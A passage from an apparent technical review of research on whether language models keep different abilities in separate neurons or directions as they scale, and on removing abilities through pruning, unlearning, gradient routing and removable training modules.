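The theory also assumes that isolating important features in single neurons improves predictions. The evidence is mixed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity. It also cites experiments on toy models in which adding neurons to each layer made neurons less polysemantic, which is consistent with the theory's claim that features compete for space.

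The pattern can also fail under some training methods. The number of Rosetta neurons grew steadily with size in DINOv2, a family of image models, but not in its successor DINOv3. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons organise features. The growth law may also fail for language models whose training constrains their internal activations similarly.

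## Do larger models keep different abilities in different neurons?

Large language models use partly different neurons for different kinds of ability. The degree of separation shows no trend with size between 24 and 123 billion parameters. A far smaller model separates language from reasoning but doesn't separate different kinds of reasoning, probably because it can't do the reasoning tasks. In every model tested for it, all abilities also depend on a small set of shared components, which the method used to measure this separation is likely to miss.

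### How attribution patching ranks neurons

To find out which of a model's one to three million neurons matter for a task, one could change each neuron in turn and see how the answer shifts. That would take a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It uses pairs of prompts that are almost identical but have different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". Han and colleagues ran each model on both prompts and gave neuron $i$ the score

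$$\text{attribution}_i=\left(z_i^{\text{orig}}-z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the original and the alternative prompt, and $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers the original's answer to the alternative's. The gradient $\partial m/\partial z_i$ is the rate at which the margin changes with the activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and the gradient is 0.4, its score is 0.6. Changing the activation from 2.0 to 0.5 should then cut the margin by about 0.6.

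The score is an approximation because it assumes that the margin changes linearly with activation, however large the change. It also gives zero to any neuron with the same activation on both prompts, even if the model can't work without that neuron. Han and colleagues computed the scores only at the last token of the prompt, so the scores leave out neurons that act on earlier words.

### How much do 46 tasks overlap?

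Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks and sorted them into four domains according to the brain network that handles such problems in people. The eight language tasks test grammar and word meaning. The 20 formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. The nine physical tasks include questions such as whether an iron chain dropped into a pool floats or sinks, and the nine social tasks include questions such as how someone feels after winning a competition. The sorting is partly a hypothesis, since neuroscientists haven't tested many of these tasks on people.

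All six models are fully trained and instruction-tuned. Han and colleagues tested each model only on tasks where it answered both versions of a prompt correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For each task they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They measured the overlap between two tasks by the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

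These percentages understate how many neurons the tasks share. If each task has $n$ neurons and two tasks share $k$ of them, the index is $J=k/(2n-k)$, so

$$k=\frac{2nJ}{1+J}$$

With 2,000 neurons per task, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks from the same domain share about 460 neurons, or 23% of each set. An overlap of 3.0% means that two tasks from different domains share about 117, or 6%. Two random sets of 2,000 from 2 million neurons would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share almost 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. For two tasks from the same domain, more than three-quarters of each task's top neurons are not shared, so a domain uses partly overlapping sets of neurons rather than a single block.

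Comparison with randomly chosen neurons is a weak test, because similar prompts can activate the same neurons even in a model with random weights, as *Pre-carved Niches* found for two grammar tasks. Han and colleagues did not run an untrained model, but they did test whether the meaning of the prompts could explain the pattern. Grouping the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The highest score from grouping them by prompt similarity was 0.39, using a network trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing.

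Some of that concern remains. In a regression that held prompt similarity constant, tasks from the same domain still overlapped more, but the effect was 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence-meaning network as the control, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures. Similar meaning could therefore account for a good part of the domain pattern. The control may be too strict, though, because two physics tasks that test related reasoning ought to have similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share one template with two worked examples, which could raise the overlap among them.

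### What happens when the neurons are disrupted

Overlap shows which neurons tasks share, but not whether disrupting one task's neurons also harms another task. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the model on a "target" task's original prompt, but gave the top neurons for a different "source" task the activations they would have had on the target's alternative prompt. If the target task depends on those neurons, the model should shift towards the wrong answer.

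Across 2,070 pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the source and target tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The table gives the results by domain.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost elsewhere when this domain's neurons are disrupted | Accuracy lost here when other domains' neurons are disrupted |
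|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Much of the 25.9-point drop comes from formal reasoning. Formal tasks make up 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, and they lose the most accuracy. They are also closely related, since eight of them cover four kinds of arithmetic problem, each written once in symbols and once in words. If every domain counts equally, accuracy drops 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 points across domains.

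The evidence for double dissociation is strong for language and formal reasoning, good for physical reasoning, and weak for social reasoning. Disrupting social neurons lowered performance on other social tasks only about twice as much as disrupting neurons from other domains did, and the difference was not statistically significant in either direction.

Language looks almost perfectly isolated, but the test may overstate this. In most reasoning tasks the model chooses between two grammatical answers, such as "floats" and "sinks", so damage to its grammar wouldn't show up in the score. Han and colleagues checked this with one open-ended physics question about a rubber band left in a hot car. Qwen2.5-32B gave correct physics with grammatical errors without its language neurons, and fluent sentences with wrong physics without its physical-reasoning neurons. The result fits a double dissociation,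 but it is a single example.

The size of the drop also depends on how the neurons are disrupted. Replacing their activations with those from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which is harsher than disabling them. In a repeat of the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally, this replacement lowered scores within domains by 18.3 points. Setting the neurons to zero lowered them by 5.0 points, and setting them to their average activation by 4.5. Losses in other domains also shrank, to about 0.6 points, so the damage remained selective. But the model kept most of each ability without the neurons that scored highest for it, so either other neurons can do the same work or the ranking missed some that matter.

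Disabling more neurons can remove more of the ability, but less selectively. The table shows what happened as Han and colleagues enlarged the sets of neurons. The overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses come from Qwen2.5-32B with the original method.

| Share of neurons per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost across domains |
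|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Increasing the set from 0.1% to 5% of neurons slightly more than doubles the damage to the targeted domain and multiplies the damage elsewhere by eight. Overlap rises partly because larger sets share more neurons by chance, but at the 5% level chance would give a Jaccard index of only 2.6%, so most of the observed 10.2% is real sharing. The neurons that contribute most to a task are fairly specific to its domain, while weaker contributors tend to serve several domains.

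### Does separation change between 24 and 123 billion parameters?

The study's supplement gives the results for each model. The headline averages differ slightly from the averages of these columns because each model passed a different set of tasks.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overlap within | Overlap across | Ratio | Accuracy lost within | Accuracy lost across | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
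| Mistral Small | 24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 3.5 | 23.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 12.4% | 2.6% | 4.8 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 13.9% | 2.3% | 5.9 | 26.4 | 2.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.5 | 18.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 14.2% | 3.5% | 4.1 | 25.8 | 2.3 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large | 123 | 12.5% | 2.9% | 4.3 | 23.1 | 2.7 | 8.5 |

The six models show no trend with size. The number of parameters has a rank correlation of 0.03 with the overlap ratio and 0.06 with the accuracy ratio. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the data can rule out only a very strong trend.

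Comparisons within model families give mixed results. From 32 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5's overlap ratio falls from 4.8 to 4.1 while its accuracy ratio hardly changes. From Mistral Small to Mistral Large, both ratios rise. Mistral Large is older, so the two models may differ in training recipe as well as size.

OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 at 32 billion parameters have the same number of layers, attention heads and neurons, yet their overlap ratios are 5.9 and 4.8, a gap nearly half as large as the whole range in the table. Differences in training could explain the gap. So could the choice of tasks, because a model tested only on tasks it does well may look more modular, and OLMo 2 passed only 35 of the 46 tasks while Qwen2.5-72B passed all of them.

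The fixed cutoff of 0.1% also complicates the comparison because it gives Mistral Large almost twice as many neurons per task as Mistral Small. If a task needs about the same number of specialised neurons in both models, the larger model's set includes more of the weakly involved neurons that many tasks share, which makes its abilities look less separate than they are. Halving the cutoff raised the average overlap ratio from 4.3 to 5.4, so the choice of cutoff could obscure a moderate benefit of size.

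Han and colleagues examined only finished models, so their results don't cover changes during training. Tigges and colleagues found that the attention heads that perform a single task can be replaced during pretraining in Pythia. Neither study tested whether the boundaries between domains also move.

### Is GPT-2 less modular because it is small?

As a baseline, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the six main models. They included all 46 tasks, although the model fails most of them. It answered both versions of a prompt correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal tasks, 5% on physical tasks and 9% on social tasks. The last three scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions, so it got one right and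 one wrong.

GPT-2's overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, mostly because of the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. When the researchers left out any other domain instead, the ratio stayed at 2.7 or rose above 4. GPT-2 therefore separates language from the other domains, but it hardly separates formal, physical and social reasoning from one another.

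This baseline mainly confirms that the method doesn't find false modules just because prompts are similar. Han and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that modular organisation depends on being able to do the tasks, which this result doesn't establish. Attribution scores show which neurons shift a model from one answer to the other. If the model prefers the same answer whatever the prompt, the scores can't reveal the neurons used for reasoning, because its choice doesn't depend on reasoning.

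The GPT-2 baseline also can't separate the effect of size from that of competence, because it is both much smaller and much less able than the other models. It is several years older too, and was not trained to follow instructions. The main models give some reason to favour competence as the explanation, because they differ fivefold in size but are about equally good at the tasks, and their separation of abilities does not follow size.

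Part of GPT-2's weak result may be a measurement artifact of its small size. It has 36,864 neurons, so 0.1% is only 37 neurons per task. Two tasks that share one neuron have a Jaccard index of 1.4%, and two that share two neurons have 2.8%. An overlap near the 3% typical of unrelated tasks in large models therefore corresponds to only one to three shared neurons. This coarseness adds noise, which makes differences between domains look weaker. The difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in every large model, and noise could explain some of that gap.

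Other work supports the broad division in GPT-2 between language and other abilities. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares the circuits for formal linguistic tasks, such as word formation and syntax, with the circuits for tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. Han and colleagues report that the study found some separation, but object that it puts every kind of reasoning and recall into one category, so it can't show whether, say, physical and social reasoning are separate. They also describe earlier work that located language neurons with a test borrowed from brain imaging. Disabling those neurons damaged language, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Across these studies, the division between language and other abilities is the best established, and the only one found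 in a model as small as GPT-2.

### Components that every ability needs

If abilities were fully separate, no small set of neurons would be essential to all of them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, 2026) looked for such a set in models with 0.5 to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. They measured the average size of each component's activation while the model wrote its answers and kept the components that were among the most active on all four prompts. They then disabled more and more of these, starting with the most active, until the model stopped working. They call the components disabled by that point keystone neurons.

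In Llama 3.1 8B, the set contains 30 of the 1.2 million components. Disabling them reduced MMLU accuracy from 63% to zero, and scores on mathematics, code and multilingual tests also fell to zero. Perplexity on web text rose from 9.7 to 1,939. Disabling 30 random components left MMLU accuracy at 60%. The sets hardly depended on the prompts used to find them. Five separate groups of four prompts produced sets with an average Jaccard index of 74% to 97%, depending on the model.

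Ji and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than the rest of this literature. They also count the channels of the matrices that attention heads use, which brings their total for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.7 times its number of feed-forward neurons. Some keystone neurons are therefore parts of attention, so the result doesn't show that a whole model depends on 30 feed-forward neurons.

A score of zero may also overstate what the models lost. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had only forgotten its facts would score about 25% by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer produces an answer in the required form. In Qwen3 8B, disabling 126 keystone neurons brought every test score to zero but raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after disabling random neurons. That model could still predict ordinary text fairly well, and its knowledge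 may have been largely intact. These components could support the process of writing an answer, which every test requires.

Either way, the finding is compatible with separate domains. Keystone neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have high activations that vary little between tokens. Their activations will often be nearly the same on two prompts that differ by one word, so attribution patching would score them close to zero. Han and colleagues' method finds neurons that change the model's answer, but it misses neurons that the model needs to answer anything.

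Llama 3.1 8B Instruct depends on small variations in its keystone neurons' activations from token to token, not just on their large average values. When Ji and colleagues replaced these activations with their average over a whole response, accuracy on all four tests still fell to zero.

The number of keystone neurons has no consistent relation to model size. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in Qwen3, it falls from 387 to 126, or from 0.24% to 0.01% of all components. From 0.5 to 7 billion in Qwen2.5, it rises from 57 to 966, or from 0.02% to 0.07%. From 1 to 8 billion in Llama 3, it rises from 22 to 30, but the share falls slightly. These counts are rough because the researchers tried only a few cutoffs for each model and stopped where its abilities collapsed. Keystone neurons seem to form mostly during pretraining, because in three of the four families the researchers examined, the base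 model and its instruction-tuned version shared many of them. In Gemma 3, instruction tuning replaced many of them.

Ji and colleagues also trained only the keystone neurons on 10,000 mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on one mathematics test rose from 49.6% to 51.2%, and MMLU fell by about one point. Training every parameter on the same data lowered the mathematics score to 31.4% and reduced MMLU by eight points. They read this as evidence that adjusting the shared components protects other abilities. But full training made the model worse at mathematics, which suggests badly chosen settings. The keystone weights also changed only about a five-thousandth as much as they did in full training, so the model would naturally keep its other abilities.

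### Directions separate abilities better than single neurons

Counting shared neurons can also make abilities look more entangled than they are, as in the invented layer of rotated pairs. To test for this, Saha and colleagues transformed a model's representation of a sentence, a vector $h$, into $z=Qh$ and divided $z$ into a block for syntax, a block for meaning and a remainder. They compared three kinds of matrix $Q$. A permutation only reorders the coordinates, so it can separate abilities only if single coordinates already specialise. A rotation can also separate abilities that occupy perpendicular directions. A general invertible matrix can separate directions that aren't perpendicular, and the researchers limited how much it could stretch the space.

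They trained each matrix on 3,900 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, along with versions that keep a sentence's grammar but change its words. The training pulls sentences with the same grammar together in the syntax block and sentences with the same meaning together in the meaning block. For 627 new sentences, the researchers then looked up the nearest neighbours in each block. If $a_{\text{syn}}$ is how often the syntax block finds a sentence with matching grammar, and $a_{\text{mean}}$ is how often the meaning block does, the syntax score is

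$$S_1=\frac{a_{\text{syn}}-a_{\text{mean}}}{a_{\text{syn}}}$$

The syntax score is 0 if both blocks find grammatical matches equally often and 1 if only the syntax block finds them. The meaning score uses the same scale for matches in meaning, with 1 indicating that only the other block finds them. The table gives both scores for the single nearest neighbour, with the syntax score first.

| Model | Reordered coordinates | Rotation | General invertible matrix |
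|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.95, 0.56 | 0.98, 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.79 |

In all three models, syntax and meaning separate far better along combined directions than along single coordinates. Size has no clear effect. Between the two Pythia models, the scores for single coordinates rise with size and most of the scores for combined directions fall, so the larger model's separation depends less on combining coordinates. GPT-2 XL is larger than both and shows no separation in single coordinates, but it belongs to another family with different training data.

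Two Pythia sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the smaller model also saw more tokens per parameter. Fitting the matrix may also get harder as models grow. It has about 590,000 entries for Pythia 160M, 1 million for Pythia 410M and 2.6 million for GPT-2 XL, but all three matrices were learned from the same 3,900 pairs. A larger model could therefore score lower because its matrix fits worse, even if the model separates syntax and meaning equally well.

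A flexible enough matrix might also create a separation that the model doesn't have. The study tests for this carefully, but in other kinds of network. Shuffling the labels reduced the scores in an image model to about chance. In small recurrent networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the fitted matrices scored 0.26 on the index of double dissociation, compared with 0.01 when fitted to shuffled targets. Similar checks on the language models would make their scores more convincing.

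The researchers ablated directions only in the recurrent networks. Disabling the motion directions lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, but accuracy on colour only to 84%. Disabling the colour directions had the opposite effect. Disabling the remaining directions, which the researchers had assigned to neither task, lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so two abilities that separate cleanly can still depend on a common part.

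Some abilities did not separate under any transformation. Recurrent networks were trained on 11 tasks, two of which were to say which of two stimuli was stronger, with or without a delay between them. The best dissociation score for this pair was 0.05, compared with 0.70 for two unrelated tasks in the same network. The delayed task includes the comparison, so no choice of neurons or directions can remove the comparison and leave the delayed task working.

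## Are abilities easier or harder to remove from larger models?

When researchers remove one ability, larger models tend to lose less of their other abilities, but there is little evidence that they lose the unwanted ability more completely or for longer. Results are better when training steers an ability into designated parameters from the start, and separation then improves with size in comparisons of models with up to 5 billion parameters.

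### Three tests of removal

Removing an ability from a model can go wrong in three ways. The ability may remain, other abilities may get worse, or the original ability may return after a little more training.

An ability is gone if the edited model does no better at it than a model trained without the relevant data, a method researchers call data filtering. This is a fairer standard than a score of zero, because a model can predict text fairly well on a topic it never saw in training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories sorted by topic. A model that had never seen the stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training, because most of what helps to predict such a story is common to all stories.

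The measured damage to other abilities depends on which ones researchers check. Abilities closely related to the target usually suffer most, so a test on general text can miss much of the harm. To test how easily the removed ability returns, researchers count how much text on the subject it takes to restore it. A model trained on data with the subject filtered out will also learn it from enough text, so researchers use that model as the baseline here too.

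An intervention can do well on one test and badly on another. Han and colleagues' ablations, for example, were selective but left most of each ability intact.

### Pruning neurons that matter more for one ability

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to predict computer code from trained models while keeping the ability to predict other text. They scored each feed-forward neuron $n$ by

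$$\mathrm{score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon},\qquad I(D,n)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|$$

$z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on token $d$, $D_{\text{forget}}$ is a sample of code, $D_{\text{retain}}$ is a sample of other text from the Pile, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant to prevent division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text has a score of 3. A neuron that averages 2.0 on both kinds of text has a score of 1, so it is removed later, even though it may contribute more to code.

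They zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recomputing helps because other neurons can take over the work of the missing ones. After every round, they measured how far next-token accuracy had fallen on code and on other text. They defined selectivity as the largest gap between the two drops at any round. The table gives it for their mid-sized models, along with the result of pruning units inside the attention heads instead. Dropout randomly switches off some activations during training.

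| Model | Trained with dropout? | Largest gap, feed-forward neurons | Largest gap, attention units |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica 1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

They tested each family at three sizes, from 125 or 160 million parameters to 6.7 or 6.9 billion, and report that the method works less well on the smaller models. It is less clear how much size helps. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, cutting code accuracy by about 80% also cut accuracy on other text by about 20%. This gap of about 60 percentage points is almost the same as the 1.3-billion-parameter version's best. The larger model may do better at some other round, but the figures they state don't show much gain above 1.3 billion parameters.

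The model family mattered too, since Pythia's gap was 13 points smaller than OPT's at nearly the same size. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make abilities more redundant and so harder to separate, but they found the opposite. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specific to one task. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the three families also differ in training data.

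Removing coding ability also hurt performance on other text in all of these models. At one point during removal in the largest OPT model, perplexity had risen 64-fold on code and doubled on other text. That doubling adds about 0.7 to the loss, roughly 70 times the increase that *Sparsing Law* treats as negligible.

Some of the damage may come from removing a few neurons that the whole model depends on. Pochinkov and Schoots used their method to make Llama 2 7B produce less toxic text. The first round removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention units, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round, accuracy fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that the second round removed neurons with very large activations, which fits Ji and colleagues' later work on keystone neurons. A method that protected such neurons might do much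 less harm, so the collapse isn't evidence that toxicity and general knowledge are entangled.

Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether code ability returns with retraining, because of the cost. Their result therefore supports the view that larger models have more separable neurons, but not that abilities removed from larger models are more likely to stay removed.

### Unlearning by further training

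Most removal methods don't delete neurons. They continue to train the whole model on an objective with two parts,

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}\big]$$

The forget term pushes the model away from the unwanted answers, the retain term preserves everything else, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The simplest forget term is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed, a method called gradient ascent.

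Few studies apply one such method to models of several sizes. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) does so with GPT-2 models of 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The models also saw questions and answers about half of the people, from which they learned to answer questions about the other half. The researchers then made the models unlearn one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers. They tested the result by asking questions and by having the models complete a biography.

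Larger models were easier to edit as measured by the question test, where they lost more of the targeted answers, but harder as measured by the biography test, where they kept more of the same facts. The gap between the two tests widened with model size under both gradient ascent and SimNPO, two methods that lower the probability of the unwanted answers. The question test was most clearly misleading for a third method, which trains the model to reply "I don't know". Under that method, the 20-million-parameter model's accuracy on biographies never fell below 98%.

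Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure gets harder as models grow, but the trend may instead reflect greater precision in larger models. The objective penalises only answers to questions, so a model can fully meet it by no longer answering them, even if it keeps the biographies. A larger model may have more ways to meet such a narrow objective without changing anything else. If so, a forget term that also covered biographies might remove more from large models than from small ones. The models were also tiny and trained on a single kind of text, so it is risky to extend the trend to models trained on the web.

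*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a different pattern. The researchers fine-tuned models of several sizes on a set of benchmark texts, then made them unlearn part of it, with their own method and with SimNPO. Before unlearning, the models' ability to reproduce the texts exactly grew with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{0.269}$, and their ability to recover the same content from paraphrased prompts grew as $N^{0.111}$. A model ten times as large would score 1.86 times as high on the exact test but only 1.29 times as high on the paraphrased one. After unlearning, both scores were in a similar range at every size, so the larger models had lost more. Larger models also performed better on the material they were meant to keep.

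That supports the idea that size mainly reduces the damage to other abilities. But larger models usually perform better on the retained material even before unlearning, which may explain part of the improvement. The models had also learned the texts in recent fine-tuning, and knowledge built up over a whole pretraining run may be harder to remove.

Both studies found that larger models keep more of what the retain term protects, but their results differ on how much of the target is removed. The choice of test could explain this, because a paraphrased prompt is much closer to the material that the unlearning targeted than a biography is to a question.

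Facts that appeared more often in pretraining are also harder to remove, at all four model sizes. Krishnan and colleagues repeated some people's biographies ten times as often as others. In the 20-million-parameter model, unlearning brought question accuracy below 20% for both groups, but the model kept about 20 points more of its biography accuracy for the people whose biographies were repeated more often. They found the same ordering in OLMo-7B with real facts such as capital cities, where the frequent facts had appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones.

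Some facts may also be harder to unlearn because of how a model computes them. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that easily unlearned examples depend on short pathways in the early and middle layers, while harder ones depend on longer pathways that reach close to the output. Cheng did not study model size, but larger models usually have more layers, and Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger Pythia models have more parts. Long pathways could therefore become more common as models grow.

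### Training an ability into a chosen place

The methods above start from a finished model, and researchers have to find out where the unwanted ability is. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead decide in advance where a model will store it. During training, the model processes all text in the usual way, but chosen text can update only chosen parts of the network. They do this by replacing an activation $a$ with

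$$a'=m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. The value of $a'$ is always $a$, so the model's prediction doesn't change, while the gradient that flows back through $a$ is multiplied by $m$. Setting $m$ to 1 for some neurons and 0 for others on a given piece of text sends the learning from that text to the first group.

One method for removing an ability adds extra neurons to some layers, routes the unwanted text to those neurons during training, deletes the neurons, and briefly trains the model on other text to repair the damage. It was developed on a 28-million-parameter model, with children's stories that mention trees or forests as the unwanted text, and then extended to a 0.7-billion-parameter model.

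Labels always miss some of the unwanted text, so it matters what happens to unrouted text. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the model's internal vector. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los". They use the term absorption for this effect, in which the chosen part of the network also picks up related material that nobody labelled.

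In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant that masks weight gradients instead of activation gradients. In each layer, they reserve a few neurons and one attention head for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as covering that subject updates only the reserved parameters. On some of the other text, the model runs with the reserved parameters switched off, so that it learns to work without them. The rest of the text trains the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

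They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The table compares their method with two data filters and with RMU, a standard unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted text. The middle columns show the compute penalty, which is the share of training compute an ordinary model could do without and still perform as well as the treated model. For biology, a higher penalty is better.

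| Method | Penalty, biology | Penalty, medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty, general topics | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general topics because they used the freed compute to train on more general text. Gradient masking hurts performance only slightly on general topics but substantially on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, so testing only on general text would have missed most of the harm.

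The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model needed about two-thirds as much biology text as an ordinary model sees in training before it caught up. The RMU model needed about a tenth. This is good evidence that training can be designed to make an ability removable. But the evidence comes from one model size, and the masked model is slightly worse overall, which could also slow its relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models of the same general quality, its recovery in the later stages matched that of the model trained with the biology-only filter.

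### Does less leak into the rest of a larger model?

Gradient masking can fail if unlabelled text teaches the unwanted ability to parameters that stay in the model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues measured this leakage by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the ability to remove and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled.

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the researchers zeroed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the two,

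$$\text{leakage}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007$$

Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from everything the filter misses.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, regardless of how much of the Spanish text was unlabelled. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Every model had 64 reserved neurons per layer, so the larger models isolated Spanish using a smaller fraction of their parameters.

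The researchers attribute low leakage to a self-reinforcing process. Once the reserved neurons have learned some Spanish from labelled text, the model also uses them for unlabelled Spanish text. In a model trained with perfect labels, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters, relative to the size of the weights, than English text did. The researchers did not report this measurement at several model sizes, so we don't know whether self-reinforcement explains the trend.

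The trend supports the idea that larger models separate abilities better, but a falling ratio doesn't mean that a larger model retains less Spanish after removal, because the amount of training text grew with the model. A model eight times as large, trained on eight times as much text, could have half the leakage and still retain four times as many tokens' worth of Spanish. The models are also very small. Even the largest is smaller than the smallest Pythia, and the researchers describe their experiments as a proof of concept.

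### Removable modules in models with up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues tested a related method over a much wider range. They add small modules to each feed-forward layer, one for each sensitive domain, so that the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the ordinary feed-forward layer, which is always on, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, each either on ($m_i=1$) or off ($m_i=0$). When the model trains on virology, the virology module runs alongside the ordinary layer and always learns. The rest of the model learns from that text only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the 800-million-parameter model. A higher probability makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but the model also keeps more virology knowledge when the module is off. During training on ordinary text, a random module is sometimes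 on, so that the model works with or without one.

The sensitive domains are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for a specialised codebase. To compare domains and model sizes, the researchers convert each loss into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training after which an ordinary model of the same size reached that loss. Suppose an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and its virology loss reaches 2.3 at step 30,000. If a model of the same size has a virology loss of 2.3 with its virology module switched off, its compute ratio on virology is 0.3. When the virology module is switched off, the ratio should be low for virology and close to 1 for everything else.

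The models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and each was trained on the amount of text that uses compute most efficiently at its size. This keeps tokens per parameter roughly constant, which the Pythia suite doesn't do. As models grew, a filtered model fell further behind an ordinary one on the domains removed from its training data, while the gap stayed small on the domains it kept. The models with removable modules performed about the same as the filtered ones at every size.

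This is the best evidence that removal can keep working as models grow, but we can't infer much about modularity from the widening gap alone, because it also appears with data filtering, where there is nothing to separate. The gap probably widens because a larger model learns more from the same domain, so its performance suffers more without that knowledge. The new result is that modules can match filtering in models with billions of parameters, using one training run instead of one for every combination of abilities.

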